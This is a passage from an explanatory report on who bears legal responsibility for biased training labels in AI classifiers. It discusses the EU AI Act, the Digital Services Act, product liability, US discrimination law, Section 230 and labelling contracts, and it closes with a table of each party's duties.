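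Fuller records have drawbacks. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn against pressing authors to collect unnecessary sensitive details about annotators. Miceli and colleagues want records to also cover the working relationship, including who chose the categories and under what conditions people applied them. They point out that clients often regard this information as a trade secret, and that workers may fear losing access to work if they document problems.

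Such records should also include time limits, though Kunilovskaya and colleagues did not look for them. If annotators had ten seconds per comment, an investigator who had the instructions and the votes but didn't know about the limit might mistake a rushed annotator for a careless one.

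## What the law requires of each party

Most law relevant to biased labels regulates finished systems or the decisions people make with them. The European Union's AI Act also regulates the labelling of training data, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Toxicity and spam classifiers almost certainly fall outside that class, and the rules start in December 2027 for most systems inside it.

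### The AI Act's rules on labels

The Act calls the developer of a system its "provider". Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage their training and test data properly. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* includes annotation, labelling and aggregation in this requirement. The provider must also state what the data are supposed to measure, examine them for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures against any it finds.

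For example, a program that marks school essays is high-risk because it evaluates what pupils have learned. Its labels are the marks teachers gave to earlier essays. If those teachers marked down pupils who wrote in a dialect, the developer would have to look for this bias and reduce it. The developer would also have to state whether the marks measure the quality of the argument or the use of standard grammar. The duty also covers the test essays, so cleaning up the training labels would not be enough.

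Article 10 of the EU AI Act lets the developer decide what counts as a correct label. It requires data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible" but doesn't define an error. The data must represent the people on whom the system will be used, not the people who label it, so a developer could collect essays from every kind of school and have the same three teachers mark them all. Examining the data for bias, which the Act also requires, might reveal a bias those teachers share, but only if the developer compared their marks with other teachers' marks.

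These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attribute the compliance problems to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only bought time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so she is unlikely to want stricter rules on labels.

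### Whether a moderation classifier is high-risk

Annex III, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 3 High-Risk AI Systems Referred to in Article 6(2)*, lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and elections. The list does not include content moderation or spam filtering, and it is exhaustive according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

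Under the draft, a system is high-risk if its purpose is to influence how people vote, but a general recommender system that happens to affect political opinions is not. By the same reasoning, a spam filter that catches more of one party's mail, the issue in the Gmail dispute, isn't high-risk unless its provider intended it to influence how people vote.

The European Commission can't easily close this gap. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) explains that the Commission may add new uses only within the eight existing areas. Moderation does not obviously belong to any of them, and the Commission doesn't have to review the areas themselves until 2 August 2028. Many member states told the Commission they saw no need to change the list yet, largely because the rules had not started to apply.

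The same classifier can become high-risk when a buyer uses it for a different purpose. Suppose an employer buys a toxicity classifier built for online comments and uses it to score staff messages for performance reviews. Evaluating workers is on the list of high-risk uses, so the employer becomes the provider and is responsible for labels it never commissioned. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the original developer must supply documentation, give technical access and disclose known failure modes, which would include a tendency to over-flag African American English (AAE). The developer does not have these duties if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn the product into a high-risk system, and a sentence in the product's terms might be enough to do that.

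Labelling platforms may also run high-risk systems, because the high-risk entry on evaluating workers covers people who work through platforms. A program that learns which annotators seem unreliable and stops offering them tasks would probably count as high-risk. From December 2027, its developer would have to examine its data for bias, though no such rule would apply to the toxicity labels it helps to select. A simple agreement score such as Cohen's kappa might not count as AI.

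A separate directive on platform work, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, gives annotators in the EU some protection. It entitles them to have a human review an automated decision to suspend their account or refuse payment. This could help an annotator whom a filter removed for holding a minority view. The directive does not cover annotators working outside the EU, such as those in Venezuela.

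### Suppliers, deployers and sensitive data

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with anyone who supplies tools, services or processes for it. The agreement must specify the information and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) describes the rule as covering suppliers of inputs, and the related *Recital 88* (Mishcon de Reya) mentions services for training and testing models. Neither mentions labelling, but the rule seems to cover a company that sells labels for an essay-marking program.

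Such an agreement could require the platform to provide each annotator's votes, the time limits and a description of the annotator pool. But the Act leaves these details to the two companies, and the Commission's AI Office can only recommend model contract terms. The rule also exempts suppliers who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence. If that exemption covers datasets, a developer could train on old public labels whose creators owe it no information about the annotators.

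The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and assign competent people to oversee it. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also check that input data are suitable, but only if they control those data. Article 26 does not require them to examine the training labels or compare false positive rates between groups, although the provider's instructions might. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

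Testing for bias often requires data on race, sexual orientation or political opinions, which EU privacy law restricts. The Act originally gave only providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus adds Article 4a, which extends that basis to deployers and to developers of other AI systems, including ordinary moderation classifiers, where the use is strictly necessary.

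A developer might rely on this to compare the labels of annotators from different ethnic groups. But it would have to show that other data, including anonymised data, would not be enough, and delete the sensitive data once it had corrected the bias. An investigator years later might therefore find the labels but no record of the annotators' backgrounds. Age and gender aren't in the specially protected category, so ordinary privacy rules apply to them.

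Language models trained on preference labels come under a separate chapter of the Act. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document their training data and their methods of detecting identifiable biases. Regulators can request this documentation, but the public has no right to see it.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, is the most relevant law when a social network removes a comment in the EU. Suppose the woman whose remark about a friend was removed as toxic lives there. The network must give her its reasons and tell her whether it used automated means. She then has at least six months to complain, and the network may not decide her complaint by software alone. If she loses, she can go to court or to a certified dispute body, whose decisions do not bind the network. Small companies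 are exempt from most of these complaint rules.

Under this procedure, the network could restore her comment the same day without correcting the labels or changing the classifier. The classifier would then keep removing similar comments by people who didn't complain.

The DSA's reporting rules come closer to addressing the problem. Platforms must publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break these indicators down by official EU language, but they need not do so by dialect or social group. In the earlier example of false positive rates, the network could report the overall 5 per cent and leave out group B's 12 per cent if both groups wrote in English.

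Even the overall figure will be too low if the test labels share the annotators' bias. If the network counts successful complaints instead, it will miss everyone who gave up.

The DSA also requires the largest platforms to assess each year whether their services, including their moderation systems, endanger fundamental rights such as freedom from discrimination. They must reduce the risks they find and pay for independent audits, and the Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. These rules are probably European regulators' strongest tool against biased moderation labels, because a serious assessment could include testing the classifier on different dialects and tracing errors back to the training data. But the DSA largely lets platforms choose how to carry out the assessment.

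The same law also encourages platforms to remove hate speech quickly. In January 2025, a code of conduct on hate speech became part of the DSA framework. Under the code, platforms commit to reviewing most reports from certain organisations within a day. According to ALAIT's *AI-Based Offensive Speech Detection in Social Media* (2024), those who lose from automated moderation include marginalised groups, whose posts AI often wrongly classifies as hate speech, and people in precarious jobs who label distressing material. The DSA gives the marginalised groups a way to complain but does little for the labellers.

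A developer that only sells the classifier has no duties under the DSA, which binds the service hosting the comments. Private email doesn't count as an online platform under the DSA, so these rules on complaints and risk assessments don't cover Gmail's spam filter.

EU equality law might offer the woman another route. A directive from 2000 bans indirect racial discrimination in services available to the public. Indirect discrimination includes a neutral practice that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage without a good justification. She wouldn't have to prove that any annotator was prejudiced, but she would need evidence that the classifier treated her group worse. The error rates published under the DSA do not provide that evidence.

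### When biased labels make a product defective

The new Product Liability Directive, which EU member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Developers must compensate people for certain kinds of harm caused by defective software, even if the developers were not careless. Software is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or the law requires, and biased training labels could make it defective.

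Suppose dermatologists labelled photographs for a skin cancer screening program and missed tumours more often on dark skin than on light skin. The program could learn to miss them too. A patient whose treatment came too late could claim for the injury, and the label bias would explain the defect. She would not have to identify which dermatologist made which mistake. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the developer refuses.

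The woman whose comment disappeared is in a much weaker position. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Under its recitals, discrimination alone does not lead to compensation. She could perhaps argue that the network destroyed her data, but that argument is weak because the network can restore the comment, and the comment's monetary value would be hard to establish.

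The labelling platform would probably not be liable either. The directive extends to makers of defective components, but its recitals exclude mere information from the definition of a product. No court has yet applied the new rules to training labels. The directive covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so older classifiers remain under the old rules. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by careless use of AI.

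### Discrimination law in the United States

US federal law has no general equivalent of Article 10. The main question is whether a decision discriminated against someone in a regulated field such as employment, housing or credit. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a person can win an employment case without proving prejudice if a neutral practice disproportionately excludes a protected group.

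Suppose an employer uses a classifier trained on old applications that recruiters labelled "promising" or "not promising". It passes 60 of 100 white applicants and 42 of 100 Black applicants. The pass rate for Black applicants is 70 per cent of the rate for white applicants, below the four-fifths ratio that federal agencies have traditionally treated as a warning sign. The employer must then show that the classifier is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if it does, an applicant can win by identifying an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

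Label bias matters most at these last two stages. The classifier's accuracy in predicting recruiters' judgments is weak evidence for the employer if those judgments were biased. Records of job performance after hiring would be a better test, though managers' ratings can be biased too. The applicant could argue that relabelling the data is the less discriminatory alternative.

Federal enforcement of this doctrine has weakened. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and in December the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. Because Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991, an executive order can't abolish it. Applicants can still sue employers, but they have fewer ways than a federal agency to get a company's training data.

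### Mobley v. Workday

Employers often buy their hiring software, which raises the question of whether an applicant can sue the supplier. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

Workday replied that employers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated their traditional task of rejecting applicants to its software. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claim. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim.

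Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates or examined who had labelled its training data. But the agency theory would weaken developers' familiar defence that they supply a score and the client makes the decision. The theory fits a developer whose software screens people out better than it fits a labelling platform, which takes no part in hiring decisions, or an annotator, who is even further removed from them.

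### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability when they restrict, in good faith, users' material that they consider obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Because the test is what the service considers objectionable, an honest moderation mistake caused by biased labels would normally be protected.

Another clause protects anyone who gives others the technical means to restrict such material. In 2009, the Ninth Circuit applied it to a company whose security software had blocked another firm's programs. The developer of a toxicity classifier could argue that it is protected too. But the court later denied this protection to a company accused of blocking a competitor's software for commercial advantage.

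Courts have also used Section 230 to reject discrimination claims. In 2015, a federal court in California dismissed a Sikh group's claim that Facebook had blocked its page in India because of religion and national origin. In 2023, another judge there dismissed a case by Black and Hispanic video makers who said YouTube's automated moderation treated them unfairly, because he found that they had not alleged enough facts to support the claim. People outside a company rarely have the disaggregated data or test results needed to allege such facts. The Republican committee's lawsuit over Gmail also ended before anyone had to disclose how users' reports affected the filter.

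Section 230 protects companies that handle other people's material, so it may not protect a chatbot's own answers. If preference labels taught a chatbot to give worse answers to speakers of African American English (AAE), its developer would find it harder to claim immunity. The speakers would still need to sue under a law that prohibits the difference in treatment.

### What contracts add

Where no statute applies, the contract decides who pays for bad labels. Under Amazon's terms for Mechanical Turk, the client and the worker were the parties to each task, and Amazon was the operator of the marketplace. Managed labelling companies take on more responsibility, and may promise a level of accuracy or offer to redo faulty work.

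A contract that promises accurate labels doesn't necessarily cover annotator bias. Suppose it requires 95 per cent of labels to match the developer's answers to a set of test items. If those answers treat friendly swearing in African American English as toxic, biased labels satisfy the contract and an annotator who understands the dialect fails the check. If the contract instead measures agreement with the majority, that annotator is penalised whenever the other annotators don't know the dialect.

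A more useful clause would define a correct label and set a separate accuracy target for each relevant dialect or group. For African American English (AAE), it could require speakers of the dialect to write or review the test answers. The platform could then be in breach if its labels were accurate overall but missed the target for AAE.

Business contracts commonly cap a supplier's liability at roughly the fees paid. If a developer pays a platform 5 cents a label for three labels on each of 10,000 comments, the fees come to $1,500. A cap at that level would let the developer recover the price of the labels but not the cost of retraining the classifier or settling with a deployer, so the platform would have little financial reason to look for bias unless its clients asked for it. The cap binds only the companies that agreed to it. Under the Product Liability Directive, for instance, a developer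 can't use a contract to escape its liability to an injured patient.

### Liability so far

No court or regulator appears to have held anyone liable for annotator bias itself. In one of the closest American cases, the Federal Trade Commission took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The commission alleged that the system produced more false matches in mainly Black and Asian areas, and that Rite Aid had not properly tested its accuracy or prevented staff from adding poor-quality images. In a 2023 settlement, Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for security. The commission pursued Rite Aid as the deployer, for how it used the system, and did not have to show that anyone had labelled the training data unfairly.

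| Party | Main legal duty | Who enforces it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Do the work as agreed | The platform or client, by refusing pay or further work | No specific duty to avoid biased labels, and little protection when objecting to biased instructions |
| Labelling platform | Agree in writing to give developers of high-risk systems the information they need, from December 2027 in most cases | National authorities, and the developer through its contract | Does not cover labels for ordinary toxicity or spam classifiers |
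| Developer | Examine labels for bias in high-risk systems, from December 2027 in most cases; compensate people injured by defective software | National authorities and courts | Ordinary moderation is not high-risk, and discrimination alone is not compensable as a product defect |
| Deployer | In the EU, explain removals, handle complaints and report error rates; in the US, avoid unlawful discrimination in fields such as hiring | The Commission, national regulators and courts | No required error rates by dialect or group in the EU, and broad immunity for moderation in the US |
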